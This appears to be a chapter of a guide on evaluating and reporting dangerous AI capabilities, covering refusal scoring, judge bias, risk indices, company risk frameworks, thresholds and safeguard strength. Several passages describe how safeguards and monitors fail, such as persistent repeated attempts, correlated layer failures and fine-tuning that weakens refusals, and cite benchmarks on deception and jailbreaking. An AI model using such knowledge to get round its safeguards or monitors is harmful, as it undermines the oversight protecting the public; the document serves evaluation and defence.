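Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 have almost identical average knowledge scores but are 29.7 points apart in defence, one of the clearest contrasts in the study. Much of the gap depends on how one scores empty replies. Three of the Claude models often returned an empty reply with no error message, in up to 78.6% of turns for Opus 4.8. Jin and colleagues think a filter run by the provider removed these replies before they reached the user, and they scored each empty reply as a successful refusal.

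Counting an empty reply as a successful defence is fair for an ordinary customer, who received nothing harmful. But the score then describes the provider's whole service, and the model alone might do much worse. When only conversations with at least one visible reply are counted, the defence score of Claude Opus 4 drops from 89.9 to 72.8, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3 shrinks to 12.6 points. Opus 4.8 hardly changes on the same count, from 99.6 to 98.3. As a worst case, Jin and colleagues also gave zero to every conversation in which all the replies were empty, which lowers Opus 4.8 to 23.7. Without the filter, that model could score almost anywhere between 23.7 and 99.6. People assessing the commercial service can use the 99.6, but those worried about theft of the model need to see the whole range.

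Another problem is that the automated judge gave higher scores than human experts did. Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing the judge's marks. The judge's scores were on average 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for severity. The higher defence scores make models look safer than the experts thought, while the higher severity scores make them look more dangerous.

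A combined index could easily hide both errors. Suppose someone reversed the defence score, so that a higher number meant more danger, and averaged it with severity. On the items the experts checked, the judge's marks would give an index of about 39 and the experts' marks about 42. The index would look nearly right even though both of its parts were about 20 points off, because the errors would mostly cancel out.

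The judge's defence scores exceeded the experts' by a median of 3.5 points on conversations that most of the experts called safe and 46 points on those they called unsafe, so subtracting 23.8 from every score would not correct the error. Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to rank models, not to measure how dangerous they are. The judge's ranking of individual items correlated with the experts' at 0.78 for defence and 0.63 for severity.

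I would trust the severity ranking less than the defence ranking.

All 12 models score within 8.6 points of each other on severity. The judge, itself an OpenAI model, scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the average of five other AI judges, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points higher for the other model families. This bias could easily change the ranking.

Even a profile contains weights, because each entry combines several components. Jin and colleagues add up four components, worth 25 points each, to get a defence score, and do the same for severity. They also merge biology and chemistry, so the 89.9 for Claude Opus 4 combines a 97.0 in biology with an 82.0 in chemistry. The knowledge entry mostly tests general science, since only 304 of the 3,773 questions concern specific hazards. The models rank in nearly the same order on those 304 questions alone, so the main risk is that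 someone mistakes the entry for a direct measure of hazardous knowledge.

### Three published indices

The Risk Index from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, is a simple average of six test scores on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is on biology questions that have both peaceful and harmful uses |
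| Agent Red Teaming | How well it withstands attempts to get round its safeguards |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure leads it to give deliberately false answers |
| Machiavelli | Strategic deception in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | How likely it is to take harmful actions in text adventure games |

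The Center for AI Safety runs all the tests itself, which makes the scores easier to compare than figures from different developers' reports. When it launched the index in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average score, 33.6, and the newsletter called it the safest frontier model.

A plain average treats the six tests as interchangeable. If a model's virology result got worse by 30 points, the index would rise by five, but a 30-point drop in overconfidence about exam questions would cancel that rise. Nobody trying to prevent biological attacks would accept that exchange. Only one of the tests is about biology, and none measures whether a model can break into a computer network. The index is a rough guide to how well a model behaves, which might interest a company choosing a chatbot, but a release committee couldn't use it to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

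Concordia AI calculates a separate Risk Index for each of its four domains, so an improvement in one can't cancel a decline in another. Each index uses a capability score and a safety score, and the safety score reflects, for example, how often the model refuses harmful requests. In the first edition, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI reported that the highest index value so far had risen over the previous year by 31% in cyber, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control.

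Concordia AI did not include the formula in its launch announcement, and those percentages are hard to interpret without it because two reasonable formulas can give different growth rates for the same change. Suppose a model scores 80 for capability and 60 for safety, 40 points short of full safety, and the next version scores 90 for capability and the same for safety. If the index multiplies capability by the safety shortfall and divides by 100, it rises from 32 to 36, or 12.5%. If it averages capability and the shortfall, it rises from 60 to 65, or 8.3%.

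Concordia AI also compares models without weighting capability against safety. It puts a model on its "Risk Pareto Frontier" if no other model has both a higher capability score and a lower safety score. In the first edition, most models on this frontier were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety. The frontier doesn't rank the models on it, but it shows officials which ones to examine first.

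The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) reports that Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its monitoring platform on 19 July 2026. Anyone who compares index values from the two versions should first check whether the method changed.

SecureBio has a narrower index, the Bio Capabilities Index, which combines capability results. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, with over a dozen metrics, and SecureBio runs every model with the same configuration. SecureBio reports the effectiveness of safeguards separately, so a reader can take a rise in the index as a sign that models are getting better at biology, whatever has happened to their safeguards.

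Refusals can still distort the capability scores that go into such an index. When SecureBio tested a pre-release model on human pathology and molecular biology, only Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 did better after a correction for refusals. Those two models refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions but do better on the ones they answer. Leaving out refused questions avoids mistaking refusal for inability, but it may make a model look more capable than it is, because those questions could be the hardest ones. The writer should say how the testers scored refusals.

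### How the Epoch method works

SecureBio's index uses the method of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the general index puts scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale. An average cannot cope well with tests that a model never took or tests that have become too easy, and the Epoch method deals with both. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

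expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, which is the index value, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Epoch AI compares them to chess ratings, which both players and puzzles can have. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. The slope, *α*, sets how quickly the score changes as capability moves away from that point, and *e* is the constant 2.718 (rounded).

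Two benchmarks with the same difficulty can have very different slopes. Epoch AI puts both WeirdML and ARC-AGI at a difficulty of 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates these two models better, but it is less useful for comparing models far above its difficulty, which all score close to 100%, or far below it, which all score close to 0%.

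Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit all the scores it has. It doesn't use release dates or how much computing went into a model. Each model gets an average estimate with a 90% interval. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

Gaps in the data are normal. The dataset in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the method, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about four in five were missing. A model's average score from such a table would depend heavily on which benchmarks the model was tested on.

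The formula avoids this problem by accounting for difficulty. Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130 and a hard one 150, both with a slope of 0.1. Model X took only the easy test and scored 73%, which corresponds to a capability of about 140. Model Y took only the hard test and scored 38%, which corresponds to about 145. Y ranks higher, although its score is roughly half of X's. The difficulties are not set by hand but estimated from the scores of models that took both tests. If such models typically score 62% on one test and 18% on the other, the second must be a good deal harder.

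This works only if enough models have taken more than one of the tests. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. It then keeps all of that model's scores, even those near 0% or 100%.

The same formula limits the influence of saturated tests, on which the best models score close to full marks. On the easy test above, a rise in capability from 130 to 140 takes the expected score from 50% to 73%, but a rise from 165 to 175 takes it only from 97% to 99%. A couple of badly worded questions could produce that smaller difference. Scores at that level are therefore weak evidence of which model is better, and the estimate depends mainly on harder tests. Tests that are too hard also make estimates less reliable. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models had yet done well on them.

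Saturation is already a problem in biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND applied item response theory, the branch of statistics behind the Epoch formula, to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer carry useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real-world risk. An average would make such gains look smaller. If models already solve 80 of 100 tasks every time, and success on the other 20 rises from 10% to 50%, the average rises only from 82% to 90%.

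### What a fitted index can't show

The method assumes one number can describe what an AI model can do. Ho and colleagues admit that this assumption is false but use it because it is simple. It is often a good approximation. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, their statistical model explained an average of 71% of the variation in results. But Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its own field.

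That exception matters a great deal for dangerous capabilities. A model trained mainly on biology could have a modest general index and still be the most useful model available to someone planning a biological attack. SecureBio reduces the problem by staying within one field. But answering questions about viruses and carrying out a long task with software tools are different skills, and a model may be much better at one than the other.

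The method still leaves hidden weights in the score. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty gives it about twice the weight, although the questions are the same. An organisation that adds four similar virology tests to its index gives virology more weight, whether or not it intends to.

The values are also awkward to use as thresholds. Epoch AI says that a value means nothing by itself and is only useful for comparing models. It recalculates the index as new results arrive, so an old model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. A company that promised stronger safeguards at 155 points would have to keep using a fixed version of the index, or the level of capability that 155 points represents could change.

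An index of this kind is most useful for following trends. In their historical data, Ho and colleagues found that capability rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none, so they recommend treating a detection as a reason to investigate. Epoch AI runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect on the index of developers publishing only their best scores, but doesn't remove it.

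### How the rule can decide the ranking

Suppose testers score two models from 0 to 100 on three dangerous capabilities. Model A scores 90, 20 and 20, and Model B scores 50 on all three. Safeguards miss 10% of attempts to misuse Model A and 30% of attempts to misuse Model B.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Looks more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 43.3 | 50 | B |
| Maximum | 90 | 50 | A |
| Maximum × share of misuse that safeguards miss | 9 | 15 | B |
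| The same, with safeguards removed | 90 | 50 | A |

The mean suits an official who wants to know whether models are getting more dangerous overall, provided that the three scales are comparable and no danger is much worse than the others. It is a poor rule for a release decision, because two low scores can offset one very high one, even though being bad at chemistry doesn't make a model less useful for a cyberattack.

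The result also depends on how the dangers are weighted and divided into rows. Equal weights make each danger count for a third. If the danger on which A scores 90 gets more than about 43% of the weight, with the rest divided equally, A overtakes B. Splitting one danger into two rows can also put A ahead. If the first danger were biological and chemical harm combined, as in OpenAI's framework, and A scored 90 and B 50 on both halves, two separate rows would raise A's mean to 55 and leave B's at 50.

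The maximum suits a decision about whether a model needs stronger safeguards or better protection against theft, since one severe danger is enough to justify either. It ignores every score but the highest, so a model with 90 on all three dangers would get the same result as A. It is also more affected by chance, because the highest of several imprecise scores is likely to be one that came out too high, and this gets worse as the number of tests grows. It makes sense to repeat the test that produced the maximum before acting on the score.

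Multiplying by the share of misuse that safeguards miss suits a decision about offering a model through the company's own service. If the safeguards are perfect, the combined score is zero however capable the model is. This seems right, and an average would not produce it. But the combined score is valid only while the safeguards are in place. Publishing the model's weights lets users remove the safeguards, so a company that plans to do this should look at the 90 and the 50.

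The 9 and the 15 also assume that each misuser tries once. If the shares apply to each attempt and the attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting past A's safeguards and a 97% chance of getting past B's. The products are then 59 for A and 49 for B, so A is again the more dangerous model. A's product first exceeds B's at the seventh attempt. A provider may close an account after a few failures, which is a reason to measure how safeguards perform against persistent users before using the shares in a combined score.

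The FUSE results contain a real case of such a reversal. Jin and colleagues multiply the share of questions that a model answers by the severity of its answers and call the product expected harm, which they report alongside the profile rather than in it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 0.82 × 77.96, or 63.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which never refused, scores 1 × 69.60, or 69.6, so the newer model looks safer. But only 1% of the newer model's replies were refusals in visible text, and another 17% were empty. If the questions that got empty replies had received answers of the usual severity, its expected harm would be 77.2, well above the older model's.

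Multiplying results into one score can also make different problems look the same. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have almost equal expected harm, at 69.6 and 69.0, but GPT-3.5 Turbo answers every request with somewhat milder content, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro answers less often with more severe content. GPT-3.5 Turbo would improve most from training it to refuse, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro also needs work on what it writes when it complies. Developers can see this difference only in the separate results.

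For most decisions about a single model, the profile should therefore be the main record, with an index beside it if readers need a quick comparison or a trend. Whoever calculates the index should choose the rule before seeing the scores, and print the weights and entries next to the result. It also helps to try a few other reasonable weightings and report any that change the order. For the two invented models, the note under the table could read "B ranks as more dangerous on the mean, but not if the first danger gets more than 43% of the weight."

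## Setting risk levels and accounting for safeguards

Company policies usually set rules by risk level, such as High or Critical, so someone has to decide which level the test results support. That person also has to say whether the level describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards, because the two can differ greatly.

### OpenAI's scorecard and the reports that replaced it

OpenAI (2023) proposed a scorecard in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. The scorecard covered four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category got a risk level from low to critical, once before safeguards and once after.

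For CBRN, for example, a model was rated low if it was about as useful as textbooks and search engines, and medium if it gave existing experts meaningful help with a known threat. It was rated high if it gave such help to anyone with basic training, and critical if it gave such help to anyone, with or without training. The high and critical definitions also had separate clauses for experts who used a model to create new threats.

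| Level | Consequence if reached before safeguards | Consequence if it remains after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | None | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| Medium | None | OpenAI may deploy the model |
| High | Stronger security against theft | No deployment, but development may continue |
| Critical | Stronger security, and dependable evidence that the model won't begin critical-risk tasks unless told to | No further development, except to make the model safer |

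One category was enough to trigger these rules. OpenAI could not release a model rated high for cybersecurity after safeguards, even if it was rated low in every other category, so in practice the highest category rating counted, not the average. OpenAI planned to run the same tests on two versions of each model: one tuned for the misuse in question without safeguards, and one with safeguards. It admitted that its definitions of the medium and higher risk levels were speculative.

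The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has only two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI dropped Low and Medium because they had played no part in how it ran the framework. That makes sense, since OpenAI could deploy a model at either level, but readers lost a way to see a model moving up the scale before it reached High.

OpenAI also changed the framework's categories. It removed persuasion and split up model autonomy, and it now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Long-range autonomy and self-replication, which were part of model autonomy, became research categories, as did nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI studies research categories but does not hold them to High and Critical thresholds.

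The risk levels that kept their names still changed in meaning. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could help anyone at all make a known biological threat. The 2025 definition of Critical no longer includes this, and help for novices with a basic technical background counts as High. Comparing levels from different years therefore requires checking which version of the framework the developer used.

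OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a Capabilities Report has replaced the scorecard and that a new Safeguards Report accompanies it. OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has reached that level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study.

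If the model has crossed a capability threshold, the Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur in the planned deployment. It matches each one to safeguards, gives the evidence that they work, and assesses the residual risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

OpenAI used to repeat the capability tests on the safeguarded model, a method it has since called "flawed". It did not explain why in detail, but one problem is that a model that refuses every question in a biology test scores zero. Such a model might have looked harmless on the old scorecard, even though a determined misuser would rephrase the questions. Repeating the test also doesn't measure the effect of monitoring and account bans, which depend on a user's behaviour over time.

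But the change also removed a useful feature of the 2023 method, a named ceiling for deployment. OpenAI now has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critic of the change wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. Readers of a Safeguards Report should therefore look for the standard OpenAI applied to each safeguard, as well as the result.

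OpenAI does not seem to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May it added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August the company promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to develop the Preparedness Framework further, but its next announcement about a risk level, on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version.

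The companion document has three tiers. For cyber and CBRN, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels, and Tier 1 restores a level beneath them. Manipulation returns as a category, though OpenAI has not settled its tiers. The document also covers much smaller disasters than those the Preparedness Framework calls severe. It includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A summary that uses the word "severe" should give the figures that define it.

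### Shanghai's zones and Google's alert thresholds

Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. In a July 2025 technical report, it described a yellow line that serves as an early warning and a red line that marks intolerable risk. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine deployment with continued monitoring. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and a red rating means suspending development or deployment.

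The laboratory put none of the models it tested in the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. It put most in the yellow zone for persuasion because they measurably influenced people. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone. Colouring both cells yellow in a summary table would hide the difference between an observed effect and one the laboratory couldn't rule out, so a coloured cell also needs a word or two of text.

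Google DeepMind (2024) called its thresholds critical capability levels and defined them as the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in causing severe harm. Staff identify the main routes to a harm, then work out the least a model must be able to do to make each route possible.

Testing is periodic, so a model could pass a critical level between assessments. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore includes lower alert thresholds, designed to give warning before that can happen. For example, if a test score of 70% corresponded to a critical level and scores rose by up to 15 points between assessments, an alert at 55% would leave just enough room. If scores began to rise by up to 25 points, Google would have to lower the alert to 45% or test more often, and its policy allows both.

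When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. They may conclude that the model is still far from that level and adjust the threshold. This is reasonable if the test proved too easy, but to outsiders it looks the same as changing the threshold just because a model reached it. The summary should give the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change.

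Google announced "tracked capability levels" in an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). These levels sit below the critical ones and cover less extreme harms. They exist for CBRN and for AI research and misalignment, but not yet for cyber or manipulation. Google added them a year after OpenAI removed its own lower levels. Unlike OpenAI's medium level, they impose requirements. A model that reaches one needs an assessment of its residual risk before general release.

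### A threshold defined by comparison groups

Many policies set a threshold at "meaningful" help for novices. To test a model against that threshold, someone has to define a novice, the harm and the amount of help that counts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) does this with a list of criteria. The team came from Amazon, which develops its own models, and Nemesys Insights.

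For biology, a novice must have finished at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. The scenarios must involve at least 100 casualties. Uplift over what people can do with public tools counts as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter. Both are needed because even a trivial improvement becomes statistically significant in a big enough study.

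Participants write plans for an assigned scenario, in one of three groups:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Plans with a search engine only | Revises the plan with the model |
| B | Plans with a search engine only | Does not take part |
| C | Plans with the model | Does not take part |

Experts grade the plans without knowing which group produced them. Comparing group C with the first-day plans of A and B measures "generative" uplift, which is how much the model helps someone starting from nothing. Comparing group A's two versions measures "revisionist" uplift, which is how much the model helps someone improve an existing plan. The two could differ greatly, since a model might be poor at devising a plan but good at spotting errors in someone else's.

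The revisionist estimate can't separate the model's effect from the effect of an extra day, because no group revises its plan without the model. If group A's average grade rises from 4 to 5 out of 10, but people revising with a search engine alone would have reached 4.6, the model contributed only 0.4 points and the extra day contributed the rest. A fourth group that revised with only a search engine would separate the two effects. The generative comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it has had one day.

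Gupta and colleagues ran the study in all four domains before the model's release. Plans written with the model sometimes received ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only for radiological threats. If the threshold had been expert-level instruction alone, the model could have exceeded it in other domains too. A model can explain a topic as well as a specialist and still add little to what a novice finds by searching. Like AISI's protocol trial, the study assessed only what people wrote.

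### Ruling a capability in or out

A test's difficulty affects how strongly a pass or a fail indicates that a model is over or under a threshold. Suppose a committee thinks the two are equally likely, and then sees the result of one test. The committee can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the model is over the threshold, given the invented pass rates below.

| Test | Pass rate of models over the threshold | Pass rate of models under it | Probability of being over after a pass | After a fail |
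|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 60% | 62% | 5% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
| Saturated | 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% |

For example, 2% of models over the threshold might fail an easy test, compared with 40% of those under it. If a model was equally likely to be over or under before the test, a fail lowers the probability that it is over to 2 / (2 + 40), or about 5%. A fail is therefore strong evidence for ruling the capability out. A pass is only weak evidence that the model is over the threshold, because most models under it also pass.

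A pass on the hard test is good evidence that the model has the capability, but a fail is only weak evidence that it doesn't, since most models over the threshold fail too. The committee learns almost nothing from a pass on the saturated test. A fail would be more informative in theory, but it is so rare that the testers should first check whether the test ran properly.

Ruling out that a model is over the threshold also depends on good elicitation. If the model refuses some questions, or the testers gave it poor tools, a model over the threshold might fail the easy test 30% of the time instead of 2%. The probability that a model is over the threshold despite failing the test then rises from 5% to 43%, so the committee can no longer use a fail to rule this out.

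Similarly, OpenAI says in its 2026 companion framework that some tests can help rule out a new capability level, but that passing them does not establish that a model has reached it. When OpenAI has been unable to rule out a level, it has sometimes treated the model as having reached it, even without direct evidence.

A summary should therefore report "cannot rule out" as a third verdict, separate from "reached" and "not reached". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gave this verdict for the company's Astra model on 7 August. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* replaced it with a finding of Critical on 1 September. A summary that said "Critical" on both dates would have hidden the fact that the evidence had become stronger. With only "reached" and "not reached" available, the August result could easily have been recorded as "not reached".

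Developers can also start to reach this verdict by default. Once the easy tests are saturated, every new model will pass them, so the developer will be unable to rule out the capability in any new model, and the level will no longer distinguish one model from another. To prevent this, the entry can name the test that would settle the question and the date by which the developer expects to run it.

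### Fixing the threshold before the test

People who set a threshold after seeing the results can fit it to them, and having more measures makes this easier. Gupta and colleagues list nine measures for grading plans. With four domains, that makes 36 comparisons, or more if evaluators also compare the stages of a plan separately. If the 36 comparisons were independent and the model made no difference, there would still be an 84% chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.84).

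Someone who wanted to show uplift could present that result as the main finding, while someone who wanted to show that the model was safe could dismiss a real effect as one of the false positives. Both are much harder to do if the researchers name the main measure and the size of effect that counts before the study begins.

OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance but lets the Safety Advisory Group weigh all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. The group needs some discretion because a test may have an unforeseen fault. The Capabilities Report is easier to trust if it gives the threshold, the actual result, and the group's reasons for any departure from the threshold.

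A date on the threshold does not help much if the wording is vague. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches High in cyber if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" them against reasonably hardened targets. If a model tripled a skilled attacker's output but needed constant supervision, one reviewer could say it removes a bottleneck, and another that it automates nothing. The critic who found the safeguards standard unclear also pointed out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automated their work.

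The 2023 version gave a more testable example for medium, a time saving of more than twofold on key cyber tasks, which a trial can measure. If a level is defined only by a word like "meaningful", outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its promise, and a committee under pressure to launch will probably resolve doubts in the model's favour. Two companies' levels also can't be compared, even if both call them High.

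Precise thresholds can give warning too late, however. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is easy to check, but only after months of very rapid progress. OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which might appear sooner but is much harder to define.

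### Severity and action

A risk level can indicate how bad something is or what to do about it. People who manage software flaws use a separate scheme for each. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams, rates the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. A score from 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. The base score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow.

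Every organisation can use the same base score, which makes it easy to compare flaws. But FIRST warns that the base score measures severity, not risk. A hospital can't tell from a score of 9.8 whether to patch tonight, because that depends on whether it uses the software, and for what.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, produces a decision instead of a score. In the version used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, the user answers questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how important the affected system is. The outcome, from least to most urgent, is Track, Track*, Attend or Act. A flaw with a severity score of 7.5 that criminals are using against hospitals may therefore be rated Act, while one with a score of 9.8 that nobody is exploiting,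 on a minor system, is rated Track.

The Shanghai zones resemble SSVC because each colour comes with an instruction. OpenAI's High and Critical levels are defined by severity, but rules also attach an action to each. Its old Low and Medium levels described severity and had no action of their own, so OpenAI could run the framework without them.

Dangerous-capability summaries need both capability levels, such as "high", and action levels, such as "suspend deployment", because they have different readers. "Suspend deployment" is a clear instruction to the developer but useless to a network defender, who needs to know what the model can do. A "high" rating gives the defender some information, but a release committee could record it and carry on as before. It would be clearer to give the capability level first, then the action, who has to take it and by when.

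### Separate columns for capability and safeguards

A single risk level that accounts for safeguards can be correct at release but wrong a month later. The table shows why, using an invented model with High cyber capability.

| How people get the model | Capability | Safeguards | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the company's own service | High | Refusals, monitoring and account bans, tested in March | Acceptable; review in September |
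| With permission to fine-tune it | High | Monitoring and bans, but fine-tuning may weaken refusals | Not yet assessed |
| As weights to download | High | None that users can't remove | Not acceptable |

The capability is High in every row, and only the safeguards and the conclusion change. If the summary had said only "acceptable after safeguards", a manager might have approved the download based on tests that applied to the company's service. OpenAI's policy is to reassess a model when existing reports no longer apply because of a change in how the model is available, such as fine-tuning or the release of weights.

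Safeguards also change without any formal decision about the model. A company may loosen a filter because customers complain that it blocks legitimate work, or an outsider may find a new way round it. The safeguards column should therefore include a version and a date. The capability column needs a date too, because any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on what the model can do, as OpenAI's policy acknowledges.

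The right safeguards also depend on the stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet, because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave. Once the model has wider access, its own behaviour matters more. OpenAI says it evaluates both models and safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the next. A summary written for release would be a poor guide to the same model's risk during research.

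Conclusions about residual risk may also depend on what other companies release. Google considers whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add little danger. OpenAI reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It would also have to remain more protective than the rival.

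This argument has some force, since a misuser will presumably choose the least protected model. But it means that a model's residual risk could go from unacceptable to acceptable without anyone improving its safeguards. The writer should put such reasoning in the conclusion, not in the safeguards column, so that readers don't think the safeguards got better.

### How strong the safeguards are

The phrase "safeguards in place" is no more informative than "tests completed". OpenAI suggests tying each safeguard to a claim about how it prevents harm, then testing whether the claim is true.

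| Claim | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Misusers can't get the model to help | Resources that expert testers need to succeed; results of public competitions to find weaknesses; how often bypasses turn up in real use |
| The company catches misusers in time | Share of misuse detected; share of alarms that are correct; time taken to fix a known bypass |
| Only trustworthy people get access | Signs of abuse as the company admits wider groups of users |

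Most of these measures, like AISI's red-teaming times, depend on effort, so a finding that testers did not get past the safeguards means little unless readers know how much time, skill and budget the testers had. Public comparisons of safeguards, such as the AI Security Leaderboard that the research organisation FAR.AI published in July 2026, are likewise fair only if the testers put comparable effort into every model. A highly ranked model is harder to misuse than its rivals but may still not be very hard to misuse.

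A summary of a monitor's performance needs at least two figures, the share of harmful conversations it detects and the share of harmless ones it flags. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and that a monitor detects 95% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 10,100 conversations, of which only 95 are harmful. Even with this high detection rate, the company needs enough staff to find those 95 among the rest before the harm is done.

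Developers often rely on several layers of safeguards, and a summary can easily overstate their combined effect. If refusals and monitoring each stop 90% of misuse attempts when tested separately, only 1% of attempts will get past both, provided that the layers fail independently. But as many as 10% will get through if the monitor misses the same attempts that get past the refusals. Testers can measure the combined effect by attacking all the layers at once, and the summary should give that result as well as the separate ones.

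## Judging what a misuser could do with the model

A profile can show that a model knows a lot of biology and has weak safeguards, but not whether anyone could use it to make a weapon. Someone who wants to cause severe harm has to get through a series of steps, and most tests cover only one or two of them. Some steps require obtaining materials and working by hand, however good the model's advice is. How much the model helps also depends on what the person already knows. Most tests also leave out the people who would try to stop an attack, such as a company's security team.

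### An actor's distance to harm

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pictures an actor climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor, and the rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every actor already has some rungs. A model can add others, for example by writing code or explaining why an experiment failed, but the rungs still missing matter just as much.

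How hard a harm is to cause is separate from how bad it would be. A nuclear weapon is far out of an ordinary person's reach, because no model can supply enriched uranium or a factory. A state with a civil nuclear industry already has scientists and facilities, and CSIS cites research suggesting that AI could help such a state with some of the technical knowledge it lacks. Cyberattacks happen almost entirely on computers, so a model can help with many more of the steps and sometimes carry out most of the attack by itself.

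Someone who completes nine of ten necessary steps has usually achieved nothing, and some steps are far harder than others. Picturing the steps as rungs on a ladder can obscure both facts, because a ladder with nine of its ten rungs looks nearly finished and each new rung seems to bring the actor equally closer.

### Why the hardest step matters most

Suppose an attack has four steps. The first row shows the chances that a certain kind of actor would succeed at each step without a model, and the other rows show the chances with access to each of two models. The numbers are invented.

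| | Find the knowledge | Write a workable plan | Do the laboratory work | Avoid being stopped | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.018 |
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.054 |

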